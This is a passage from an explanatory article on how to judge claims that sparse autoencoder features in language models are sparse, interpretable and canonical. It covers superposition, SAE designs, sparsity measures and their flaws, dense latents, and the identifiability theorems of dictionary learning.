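# How to judge claims that learned features are sparse and interpretable

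## What it means to call learned features sparse and interpretable

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network computes by breaking its internal activity into parts. Much of their work since 2022 concerns features, which are properties of the input, such as "this text is in Arabic script", that a network may represent internally. They train a second network to split the first network's activity into thousands or millions of candidate features. They often report that the candidates are sparse (only a few are active on any one input) and interpretable (a person can say in words what each responds to). Some researchers also treat the candidates as the units the network itself uses to compute. These claims need different kinds of evidence, and a result that supports one may not support the others.

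### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The model's layers update this list one after another. The list at a given stage is called the activation at that stage, and it can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per number. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer contains a feed-forward block (the MLP), and each hidden unit in that block is called a neuron.

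*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for axes that the architecture makes special. The MLP applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, which makes its axes special. The residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer, has no such axes. If you rotate it and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it to compensate, the network computes exactly what it did before.

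A direction is an arrow in this space, and a neuron's axis is one arrow among infinitely many. For a direction d of length one, the dot product x · d gives the extent of an activation x along it. To compare two directions u and v, researchers use cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The value is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

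Elhage and colleagues treat features as directions of this kind. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. They consider three working definitions of a feature but commit to none.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

If every feature had its own neuron, we could interpret a network one neuron at a time, but some neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and an observer learns rather little from knowing that it is active.

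According to the superposition hypothesis, a network could store more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but for many more that are almost perpendicular. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active feature looks like faint activity in others. This interference does little harm if features are rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and reconstruct them. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When they were sparse, it began to store the others as well.

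*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an even smaller case. Two independent features f₁ and f₂, each present with probability p, are encoded in the single number h = f₁ − f₂. A nonlinear decoder reads a positive h as f₁ and a negative h as f₂. It fails only when both are present, which happens with probability p². It recovers a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99% when p is 1%. No linear decoder recovers more than half, however rare the features are.

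Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues give the simplest counterexample. If two features on perpendicular neuron axes are rotated together by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the feature directions remain perpendicular and do not interfere. Bricken and colleagues give another, with one on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron, even though there is no superposition. Researchers dispute how much neurons in trained language models mix features. Using a dictionary with more directions than the layer has dimensions therefore assumes superposition, and the polysemantic neurons that motivated this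 assumption are not enough to confirm it.

### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

The method comes from neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a code that rebuilt patches of natural images from a few elements of a learned dictionary, and the elements came to resemble the oriented edges that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Researchers applied the idea to language models on a larger scale in 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues used it on two small open models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), and Bricken and colleagues followed within weeks. Cunningham's group found the learned directions easier to describe than coordinate axes, random directions or directions from two classical decompositions, although the advantage was minimal in the final layer.

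A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation x with n numbers and passes it through two steps. The encoder computes m numbers, one for each latent:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a learned matrix, b_enc a learned offset, and σ a function that sets most entries to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents that remain:

x̂ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Each dᵢ is the direction for latent i, and together these directions form the dictionary. The researcher chooses the dictionary's width m, which is its number of latents. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents.

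Training adjusts all the weights to reduce a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty S, weighted by λ, on codes that are not sparse. Without the penalty, the problem would have no unique solution, since m is usually much larger than n. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that different codes can reconstruct the same activation equally well even when the dictionary is fixed. For instance, three unit directions at 120 degrees in a plane add up to zero, so a code with all three equally active gives the same result as a code with none active. The penalty favors the code with none active, but the code it favors may not match what the network represents.

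Two numbers usually summarize a trained SAE. L0 is the average count of latents active on one input. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures:

explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation. For a given dictionary width and training method, a lower L0 generally costs explained variance, so neither number means much without the other.

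### Four ways to enforce sparsity

SAE designs differ mainly in the function σ and the penalty that goes with it. Suppose that a toy dictionary has four latents, and that before σ acts the encoder gives them the values 5, 3, 2 and −1 on input A, and 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and −2 on input B. The four common rules keep different latents:

| Rule | Kept on input A | Kept on input B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 5, 3, 2 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 |
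| TopK, k = 2 | 5, 3 | 0.9, 0.3 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 5, 3, 2 | 0.9 |
| JumpReLU, all thresholds at 1 | 5, 3, 2 | none |

The 2023 papers used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. ReLU needs a penalty to make the latents sparse. The natural penalty is a count of active latents, but it provides no useful gradient for training. The L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' values, does provide one, but it penalizes how strongly latents activate as well as how many are active. For a single direction of length one and a true strength a, minimizing (a − z)² + λz gives z = a − λ/2, so the latent is too weak whenever it is active. Training could also lower the penalty without changing which latents are active, by shrinking every latent value and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate. The usual method prevents this by fixing each direction's length at one.

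*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies another defect of ReLU. When a feature is absent, the encoder often still gives it a small positive value, which ReLU lets through. Lowering the offset removes these false positives but also weakens true activations. The paper's JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, setting values below it to zero and leaving those above it unchanged. The penalty is the number of active latents itself. Because this count has no useful slope for training, training uses an estimate smoothed around the threshold. The researcher still has to tune λ to reach a desired L0.

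TopK removes the sparsity penalty and keeps only the k largest values on each input. Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey introduced it in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues scaled it to 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). In very wide dictionaries, many latents permanently stop firing. Up to 90% did so in Gao's tests without preventive measures, while better initialization and an extra loss term reduced this to 7% in the largest dictionary. The number of working latents therefore depends on how the dictionary is trained.

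A fixed k gives every input the same number of active latents, however complicated the input is. BatchTopK instead keeps the largest values across a batch of inputs, an average of k per input. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) found in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* that the resulting code used a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others. After training, a global threshold replaces the batch rule, so the code for one input no longer depends on the other inputs in its batch (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

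The researcher sets the average sparsity of a TopK or BatchTopK SAE, so the fact that a TopK SAE with k = 32 has 32 active latents per input is not a discovery about the network.

### Clusters as the limiting case

K-means clustering sorts data points into K groups. It assigns each point to the nearest of K centers, moves each center to the mean of its points, and repeats until the centers barely move. *Minimalistic Unsupervised Learning with the Sparse Manifold Transform* (2022) formulates this as a dictionary learning problem. The goal is to choose a dictionary and a code for each point that minimize the reconstruction error, where each code has exactly one entry equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The dictionary elements are the cluster centers, and each code has an L0 of 1 by construction.

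*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) shows how an SAE generalizes K-means. K-means replaces every point in a region with the same center. A TopK SAE also divides the space into regions, one for each set of latents that can be active together, but the strengths of those latents can vary within a region. Even with k = 1 it is not quite K-means, because the one active latent can take any strength. A K-means code with 4,096 centers has 4,096 regions, whereas 4,096 latents with two active at a time allow about 8.4 million pairs. Most importantly, the SAE's regions share directions, so the latent for Arabic script can take part in many combinations, while a cluster center belongs to only one group.

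Budd and colleagues trained SAEs on 100 points from three clusters in a plane. The SAEs had a lower error than K-means, but a higher one than K-means with a separate line fitted through each cluster. However, position along one of those lines is unrelated in meaning to position along another. An SAE is less accurate than the separate lines, but its latents could mean the same thing across all the data.

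The comparison also shows that sparsity and good reconstruction together prove little. K-means with as many centers as data points reconstructs the data perfectly, with one active element per point. Gao and colleagues note that an SAE with an infinitely wide dictionary and k = 1 could likewise reconstruct every activation exactly and still have no structure worth studying. The researcher chooses both the number of clusters and the width of the dictionary, so neither is a count of what is in the data.

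### Separating the claims

Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels. The lowest is that some decoder can read a property from the activation, and the highest is that an explanation based on features predicts behavior it was not fitted to. Four claims cause most of the confusion about learned dictionaries.

The claim that a code is sparse is purely numerical. Since a setting can force a low L0, the informative claim is that a few latents are enough to reconstruct the input, and low explained variance at that L0 counts against it. Latents that are nearly always on also count against it, and a low average L0 can hide them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found latents active on more than 10% of tokens, though these made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,000. It also matters whether activity is counted per unit or per input. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* warns that units which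 are rarely active across the data need not give each input a sparse code. For example, a thousand units could each fire on 1% of inputs, but if it were the same 1% for all of them, each of those inputs would activate all thousand units.

A claim that the units are describable is a prediction about when each latent fires. The prediction is wrong if the latent fires on inputs outside the description or fails to fire on inputs that fit it. Bricken and colleagues checked for both errors in a latent they labeled "Arabic script". Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. That share rises to 98% where the latent fires strongly and falls to 25% where it fires most weakly. The latent also missed the Arabic prefix "al-" in five examples, where a different latent fired instead. This is a good result despite the gaps, but the researchers chose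 this latent because it was easy to test. Looser checks can miss such gaps. Gao and colleagues give the example of a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" earned a high score for this unit, although it is far too broad.

A latent can be sparse and interpretable even if the network doesn't use it. An SAE trains on activations alone, so a latent could reflect a regularity in the text that has no influence on the output, as Bricken and colleagues acknowledge. To test for influence, a researcher changes the latent and checks how the network's output changes. When Bricken's group removed the Arabic latent's contribution from the activation, predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. If those predictions had stayed the same, or if unrelated predictions had worsened most, the claim that the network uses the latent would have failed, even if the latent's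 description was accurate.

The strongest claim is that a whole set of features is canonical, which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, define as unique, complete and indivisible. A second dictionary that fits equally well with different latents would count against uniqueness. Completeness fails if a latent from a larger dictionary adds information that the smaller one lacks. Indivisibility fails if a latent splits into parts with clear meanings of their own, as their latent for "Einstein" split into parts that included "scientist" and "Germany".

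Sparsity can even work against indivisibility. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents, one per color and one per shape, uses two active latents to represent a blue square, while a dictionary of nine, one per combination, uses only one. The larger dictionary gives a sparser code and its latents would all be easy to describe, but each latent combines a color and a shape.

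## Measuring how sparse a set of activations is

### Few latents per input, few inputs per latent

The output of an SAE can be arranged as a table with one row per input and one column per latent. Sparsity per input, which neuroscientists call population sparseness, means few active entries in each row. Sparsity per latent, which they call lifetime sparseness, means few active entries in each column. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) warns that researchers sometimes conflate the two. In SAE papers, "sparsity" usually means sparsity per input.

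Each property has a simple count:

L0 = average over inputs of the number of latents with |zᵢ| > ε

fᵢ = share of inputs on which |zᵢ| > ε

Here ε is a small threshold and fᵢ is the activation frequency of latent i. Both formulas count the same active cells, so the frequencies of all the latents add up to L0, and the mean frequency is L0 divided by the dictionary width. Neither average shows how evenly the activity is spread. With four inputs and four latents, each of these patterns has an L0 of 1 and a mean frequency of 25%:

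| Pattern | Latents active on each input | Inputs on which each latent fires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A different latent for each input | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| One latent always on | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| One input activates everything | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Some published measures have the same problem. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) defines lifetime sparsity as the average share of samples on which a neuron is inactive. Taken over all neurons, this average must equal the average share of neurons inactive on a sample, so it gives no separate information about columns. Percentiles are more informative, and *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of each measure along with its mean.

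The threshold matters more for some activations than for others. Most SAE latents are exactly zero on a given input, so *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, counts the latents above zero. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* gives 0.00001 as the typical threshold. A latent barely above that threshold counts as much as the strongest one, so the paper adds an "effective" count, the smallest number of latents whose activations add up to 75% or 95% of the total.

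### Measures that use the strength of activations

Three older measures use all the values and need no threshold. Kurtosis describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For values with mean zero,

kurtosis = (mean of x⁴) / (mean of x²)²

A Gaussian (bell curve) has a kurtosis of 3. Higher values usually mean most numbers lie close to zero and a few lie far from it.

The Hoyer measure compares the sum of the absolute values, ‖c‖₁, with the vector's length, ‖c‖₂:

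Hoyer = (√N − ‖c‖₁/‖c‖₂) / (√N − 1)

It runs from 0, when all N entries are equal, to 1, when only one is nonzero. The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. With the entries sorted from smallest, c₍₁₎, to largest, c₍N₎,

Gini = 1 − 2 Σₖ (c₍ₖ₎ / ‖c‖₁) · (N − k + ½) / N

It is 0 when all entries are equal and 1 − 1/N when one entry holds everything. Three small codes show how the measures differ:

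| Code | L0 | L0 with ε = 0.2 | Kurtosis formula | Hoyer | Gini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| (2, 2, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| (3.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 4 | 1 | 3.98 | 0.92 | 0.68 |

For the third code, the entries sum to 4.2 and the length is √15.24, or about 3.90. Their ratio is 1.08, so the Hoyer measure is (2 − 1.08)/(2 − 1) = 0.92. By L0 this code is fully dense, although one entry holds 93% of the total. Hoyer and Gini put it much closer to the first code than to the second. If the decoder directions are perpendicular, deleting the three small entries changes the squared length of the reconstruction by only 0.2%, so the graded measures describe this code better.

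They also work on activations that are never exactly zero, which is why *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) applies both to the last hidden state of language models. But the scores depend on the choice of axes. The vector (4, 0) has a Hoyer score of 1. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives (2.83, 2.83), which has a score of 0. In a space without special axes, such as the residual stream, the score therefore partly reflects an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Comparing inputs within the same model and layer, as the paper does, at least keeps that choice fixed.

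### Six criteria for a sparsity measure

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, proposed six properties that a good measure should have and checked fifteen measures against them. Four of the properties come from the study of wealth inequality, which explains some of the names. The last column covers only the four measures discussed here:

| Criterion | Change to the code | Sparsity should | Met by |
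| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robin Hood | Move some value from a larger entry to a smaller one, keeping their order | Fall | Hoyer, Gini |
| Scaling | Multiply every entry by the same positive number | Stay the same | L0, kurtosis, Hoyer, Gini |
| Rising Tide | Add the same positive amount to unequal entries | Fall | Kurtosis, Hoyer, Gini |
| Cloning | Append an exact copy of the code | Stay the same | Gini |
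| Bill Gates | Keep increasing one entry that is already large enough | Rise | Kurtosis, Hoyer, Gini |
| Babies | Append a zero | Rise | L0, Hoyer, Gini |

The results for L0 and kurtosis depend on how each is defined. Hurley and Rickard's L0 counts zeros, so appending a zero raises it. The usual SAE version counts active latents, so an extra zero doesn't change it, and this version meets only Scaling. Hurley and Rickard's kurtosis leaves out a factor of N. With that factor restored, kurtosis also meets Cloning and Babies and fails only Robin Hood. Adding a threshold makes L0 fail Scaling, and the L1 penalty used to train the early SAEs meets only Rising Tide.

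Of the fifteen measures, only the Gini index met all six criteria. This is weaker support for Gini than it appears. The criteria overlap, since Hurley and Rickard prove that Robin Hood and Scaling together imply Bill Gates, and that those two plus Cloning imply Babies. They also concede that Cloning is debatable. When the number of entries is fixed, the Hoyer measure does as well as Gini. *On Rank Graduation Metrics for High Dimensional Ordinal Data* (2025) describes a newer family of measures that also meets all six criteria.

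The Babies property, that adding zeros raises measured sparsity, is a drawback for wide dictionaries. If k of N latents are equally active and the rest are zero, the Gini index is 1 − k/N. Ten active latents out of 1,000 give 0.99, and adding 9,000 dead latents raises this to 0.999 without improving the description. The index also barely differs between an L0 of 64 and an L0 of 128 when the dictionary has 65,536 latents (0.999 against 0.998). L0 is crude, but it is easier to interpret for codes with exact zeros, provided the distribution of activation frequencies is reported with it.

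### Sparsity imposed and sparsity found

None of these measures shows whether the sparsity comes from the data. TopK fixes L0 in advance, so L0 and the mean activation frequency are the same on random noise as on English text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) reports that an average of 0.78% of latents are active per token, which is 32 divided by the dictionary's 4,096 latents, and rightly treats the match as confirmation that the constraint works. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) calculates its expected frequency of 0.24% in the same way, from 160 active latents out of 65,536. Any code with those settings also has a Gini index of at least 0.997, whatever the data.

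Reconstruction can depend on the data even when the method fixes L0. It is therefore useful to compare how much variance a code explains at a given L0 with how much the same method explains at that L0 when fitted to data that have no sparse structure. One such control is Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations, which preserves the correlations between coordinates but removes any other structure.

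The control is needed because choosing latents separately for each input can explain a substantial share of the variance even in noise. Suppose each input is a vector of 512 independent Gaussian numbers with equal variance, and a dictionary has two opposite latents for each axis. Keeping the 32 largest coordinates of each vector, by absolute value, keeps 6.25% of the coordinates but about 32% of the variance. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) found that TopK SAEs explain about as much variance in an untrained Pythia-70m (a small open language model) as in the trained one, but it underestimates this effect. It puts the ceiling for Gaussian vectors with these dimensions at 6.35%. A figure near 6% is right for 32 axes fixed in advance, but an SAE picks different axes for every input.

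*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured the benefit of choosing directions separately for each pixel, using two sets of vectors that summarize satellite data. In one set, 16 directions chosen for each pixel from 1,024 random ones explained 78% of the variance, while the first 16 principal components, the fixed directions that capture the most variance, explained 70%. In the other set, the figures were 54% and 52%, and a trained SAE with the same L0 explained about 92%. Training clearly helped there, but it is less certain how much of the gain reflects sparse structure, because training also exploits ordinary correlations, which a Gaussian control would share.

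High explained variance at a very low L0 can look impressive without a comparison with other methods. In *StefanHex's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, StefanHex found that K-means clustering, with an L0 of 1, explained 72–87% of the variance in a model's activations, comparable to basic SAEs but below better ones. StefanHex corrected the original figures, mainly because of a different definition of explained variance, and concluded that the result was evidence neither for SAEs nor against them. Definitions still vary. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) uses the term for the recovered share of the squared norm, without first subtracting the average activation.

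Beating a matched control would show that the data have structure a sparse code can exploit, but not that the latents are the right ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) identifies that second inference as an implicit premise of SAE evaluation. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) gives a counterexample from synthetic data, in which an SAE trained with L0 below the true number of active features mixed correlated features together and reconstructed the data better than the true features did.

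### Heavy tails without sparse components

Researchers also look for sparsity in raw activations, before fitting any dictionary, by checking whether projections onto some direction have heavy tails. If a feature is usually absent and occasionally strong, its direction should have high kurtosis. But high kurtosis does not imply that a direction represents a sparse feature, as a short calculation shows.

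Let g be a vector of independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1. Multiply the whole vector by a scale s, which is 1 or 3 with equal chance. Along any direction u of length one, the projection is s times a Gaussian number, so:

mean of x² = (1 + 9)/2 = 5

mean of x⁴ = 3 × (1 + 81)/2 = 123

kurtosis = 123/5² = 4.92

The data contain no sparse components, but their kurtosis is 4.92 in every direction, compared with 3 for a Gaussian, because some vectors are longer than others. As *Exact feature probabilities in images with occlusion* (2010) points out, every projection of a Gaussian is Gaussian, so heavy tails rule out a plain Gaussian. But mixing distributions of different widths is enough to produce heavy tails.

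Several vision scientists had proposed that cells in the visual cortex are tuned to give sparse, high-kurtosis responses to natural images. In 1996 Roland Baddeley replied that image filters (grids of weights applied to a patch of pixels) give such responses simply because contrast varies from place to place. A patch of foliage, for example, has much more local variation than a patch of sky. For zero-mean filters, whose weights sum to zero, this variation in contrast alone predicted the kurtosis of the output well. *Statistics of Deep Generated Images* (2017) reports that almost any zero-mean filter gives heavy-tailed responses to natural images, and uses randomly generated filters to measure the effect.

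Baddeley also asked what would happen if a cell maximized kurtosis. Of the filters tested, the difference between two neighboring pixels had the highest kurtosis, but it also had the worst signal-to-noise ratio and looks nothing like a cell in the visual cortex. Baddeley accepted that the brain might still use a sparse code and argued only that high kurtosis is poor evidence for one. Later models of images included the variation in scale explicitly. *The local low-dimensionality of natural images* (2014) describes one of them, the Gaussian scale mixture, which Martin Wainwright and Eero Simoncelli introduced in 2000. It multiplies a Gaussian by a varying scale, as in the calculation above.

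Berkes, White and Fiser argued in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* that evidence for sparse coding from recordings of real cells was inconclusive mostly because there were no reference values for judging measured sparseness. So they compared sparseness between ferrets at different stages of development and between rats at different levels of anesthesia. The results went against the predictions of a sparse coding model.

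The scale of language model activations also varies, though usually less than in the example. *SynthSAEBench* matches its synthetic data to a layer of Pythia-160m where the norm (the length of the activation vector) averages 28 with a standard deviation of 5. Variation of that size would by itself raise kurtosis only to about 3.4. Rare extremes can raise it far more, and *Deep Latents, Long Memory* notes that a few tokens have norms 10 to 100 times larger than any other token's. If one token in a thousand had a norm ten times larger than the rest, otherwise Gaussian data would have a kurtosis of about 27. That paper excludes such tokens when it measures reconstruction, which changed the result by less than 0.03 for every model except Qwen3-8B, where those tokens accounted for most of the error.

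Differences in scale between vectors can also make an SAE look better than it is. Suppose the earlier vectors of 512 Gaussian numbers now have scales of 1 and 3, and one threshold is applied to all of them so that 32 latents are active on average. About 64 latents are then active on each long vector and almost none on the short ones. This code explains about 45% of the variance, while the same rule explains 32% on Gaussian data with the same covariance, and the 13-point difference comes entirely from scale. A better control therefore uses noise vectors with the same distribution of lengths as the real activations.

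Another check is to compare kurtosis in different directions. Suppose the data have many independent components with equal variance, each zero on 90% of inputs and Gaussian on the rest. Kurtosis is then 30 along a component, 16.5 halfway between two components, and close to 3 along a direction that mixes many of them equally. Variation in the vectors' overall scale raises kurtosis by the same factor in every direction, and dividing each vector by its length removes this effect. Kurtosis that remains high after this division, and is highest in particular directions, is much better evidence of sparse components than high kurtosis alone.

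### Latents that fire very often

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain why an L0 penalty allows very active latents, which a low average L0 can hide. Averaged over inputs, the penalty is proportional to the sum of the latents' frequencies, so one latent that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as 500 that each fire on one token in a thousand. TopK also allows such latents. Their effect on the code can be large. If just 79 latents in a dictionary of 131,000 each fired on 20% of tokens, they would contribute about 16 active latents to the average token.

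For some time it was unclear whether these dense latents, commonly defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens, meant anything. Gao and colleagues looked at the densest ones in several SAEs trained in different ways on GPT-2 small. The two densest were always the same. One was more active later in the text and fired on about 40% of tokens, and the other was more active toward the beginning and fired on about 35%. They also found pairs of latents with nearly opposite directions. The less dense latent in each pair seemed uninterpretable, and they guessed that these pairs were failures of optimization.

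Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that dense latents reflect real signals. They took an SAE trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. Training for longer did not reduce the number of dense latents. So the density originates in the activations, though this experiment alone does not show that the model uses the signal.

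Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens had a close opposite in both the encoder and the decoder. This is because an SAE latent cannot be negative, so a quantity that can be positive or negative, such as position relative to some midpoint, needs two latents, one for each sign. Together, the two can be active on most tokens, as you would expect if the quantity is always present.

Sun and colleagues then sorted dense latents by what they track. Some follow the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text, and others respond to content words or promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter. The best evidence that the model uses dense latents comes from a group that lies largely in directions with little direct effect on which token the model predicts. This group made up 40% of the dense latents in the layer the researchers examined. Removing some of these latents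 changed how spread out the model's predictions were much more than removing randomly chosen latents did. The effect shrank when the researchers held the model's normalization step fixed, which suggests that the model uses these directions to adjust its confidence through that step.

Another group of latents seems to lack a fixed meaning. In one text, a pair of these latents appeared to separate casino facts from the search for a buyer, but in another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed the model along such directions and had another language model judge which side the resulting text resembled. The judge found 2–5% of cases unclear when its examples came from the same text, and 53–80% when they came from elsewhere. A single description of such a latent would be wrong for most texts, even if the latent matters in each of them.

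The paper's title claims more than its evidence supports. The paper reports explaining less than half of the dense latents and suggests that some may be noisy mixtures of sparse features. Individual dense latents may also be arbitrary axes within a meaningful subspace. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a related workshop paper, found that training from a different seed produces the same subspace but different latents within it.

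Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) supports the more modest claim that many dense units can be interpreted. It examines the ten densest of 30 million features in a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the outputs of MLP layers. Six had plausible meanings, including commas, newlines and content words. These features did not form opposite pairs, so the pairing may be specific to SAEs.

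Treating a lower count of dense latents as an improvement is risky. Smith and colleagues added a term to the penalty that grows with the square of a latent's activation frequency. It removed most latents that were active more than 10% of the time and made reconstruction slightly worse. They were unsure whether this was progress, because some of the removed latents may have been meaningful, and the penalty may have split others into several rarer latents that are just as hard to interpret.

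## When mathematics guarantees that the right features can be recovered

An SAE can reconstruct activations well using directions unrelated to the true features. Whether this can happen depends on the data as well as the method. A dictionary is identifiable if no other dictionary fits the data equally well, apart from those that only reorder its directions or rescale them and adjust their strengths to match.

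### Why Gaussian data leave the axes undetermined

Suppose two features have perpendicular directions of length one, and their strengths are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The activations form a round cloud, which looks the same after a rotation by any angle. Axes at 30 degrees to the true ones therefore describe the data equally well, and the strengths along them are again independent Gaussians. In symbols, if A holds the directions and z the strengths, then for any rotation R

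x = Az = (ARᵀ)(Rz)

and Rz has the same distribution as z. More data cannot help, because both descriptions predict the same distribution.

If only one of the two features is active at a time, the points fall on two lines through the origin, which are the feature directions. With rotated axes, every point other than the origin would need two active latents. If k features out of m are active at a time, the data lie on many flat pieces, one for each set of k features. Identifiability then depends on whether those pieces determine the individual directions.

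### Unique codes for a known dictionary

The easier case is a known dictionary. If it has more directions than the space has dimensions, each activation has infinitely many codes, and we want only one of them to be sparse. In 2003 David Donoho and Michael Elad introduced the spark, the smallest number of directions in a dictionary that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them with all weights nonzero equals zero. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) gives a short proof that a code with fewer than spark/2 active latents is sparser than any other code for the same activation. The difference between two different codes for the same activation produces zero, so it has at least as many nonzero entries as the spark. It cannot have more nonzero entries than the two codes have together, so if one code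 has fewer than spark/2, the other must have more than spark/2.

Random directions in n dimensions have a spark of n + 1, so in a space of 768 dimensions any code with up to 384 active latents is unique. But a dictionary that contains a direction and its exact opposite has a spark of 2, so the theorem covers no code with any active latents. With near-opposites, like the pairs of dense latents that Sun and colleagues found, a tiny change in the activation can correspond to a large change in the code.

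Computing the spark is at least as hard as finding the sparsest code. A simpler test uses the mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different directions. Any s directions are independent if μ(s − 1) < 1. Uniqueness for codes with k active latents needs every 2k directions to be independent, so it is enough that

k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

This test is very conservative. Any arrangement of 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions has some pair with a similarity of at least 0.033, so the test never covers more than 15 active latents. The SAEs of this size in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* use 40. The restricted isometry property can cover more. It requires every sparse code to have nearly the same length as its reconstruction, but checking this means going through every possible set of active latents.

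### When the dictionary is also unknown

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that sparse data can uniquely determine an unknown dictionary. They assume that the data are noiseless, that each sample has at most k active features, and that any 2k features in the dictionary are linearly independent (a spark above 2k). They also assume enough samples from every possible set of k features, with sufficiently varied strengths. Any other dictionary of the same width that reproduces the data with at most k active latents per sample must then match the original, up to order and scale.

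The case k = 2 shows why it matters that features appear in different combinations. Inputs that combine features 1 and 2 lie in one plane, and inputs that combine features 1 and 3 lie in another. One plane alone doesn't determine which directions in it are the features, but the two planes meet in a line, which is the direction of feature 1.

With random strengths, k + 1 samples from each set of k active features are enough. Six features with two active form 15 sets, so 45 samples suffice. For 4,096 features with 40 active, there are about 10⁹⁶ sets, and no body of text could cover them. Hillar and Sommer note that computer experiments succeeded with less data than their bounds require, but the theorem doesn't apply to such experiments. They also leave open whether a learning algorithm will find the unique dictionary.

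A correct dictionary can look meaningless. Hillar and Sommer describe a dictionary trained on natural image patches that a random matrix had compressed to half their size. The dictionary's directions looked like noise, but correlating the learned codes with the original patches recovered the familiar oriented edges.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, relax these conditions. They allow noise, and the error in the recovered directions grows at most in proportion to it. They also require only some combinations of features to occur, provided that each feature belongs to the same number of combinations and no other feature is common to all the combinations containing it. As few as m combinations can satisfy this. The number of samples they require from each combination is still extremely large for a large dictionary.

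### Six features or nine combinations

The colored shapes of Leask and colleagues show what these conditions rule out. Give the three colors and three shapes perpendicular directions of length one, and write a blue square as

x = a · blue + c · square

where a and c are the strengths. Of the two dictionaries described earlier, the one with nine combinations has a single latent for this, with the direction (blue + square)/√2. How well each dictionary fits depends on the strengths:

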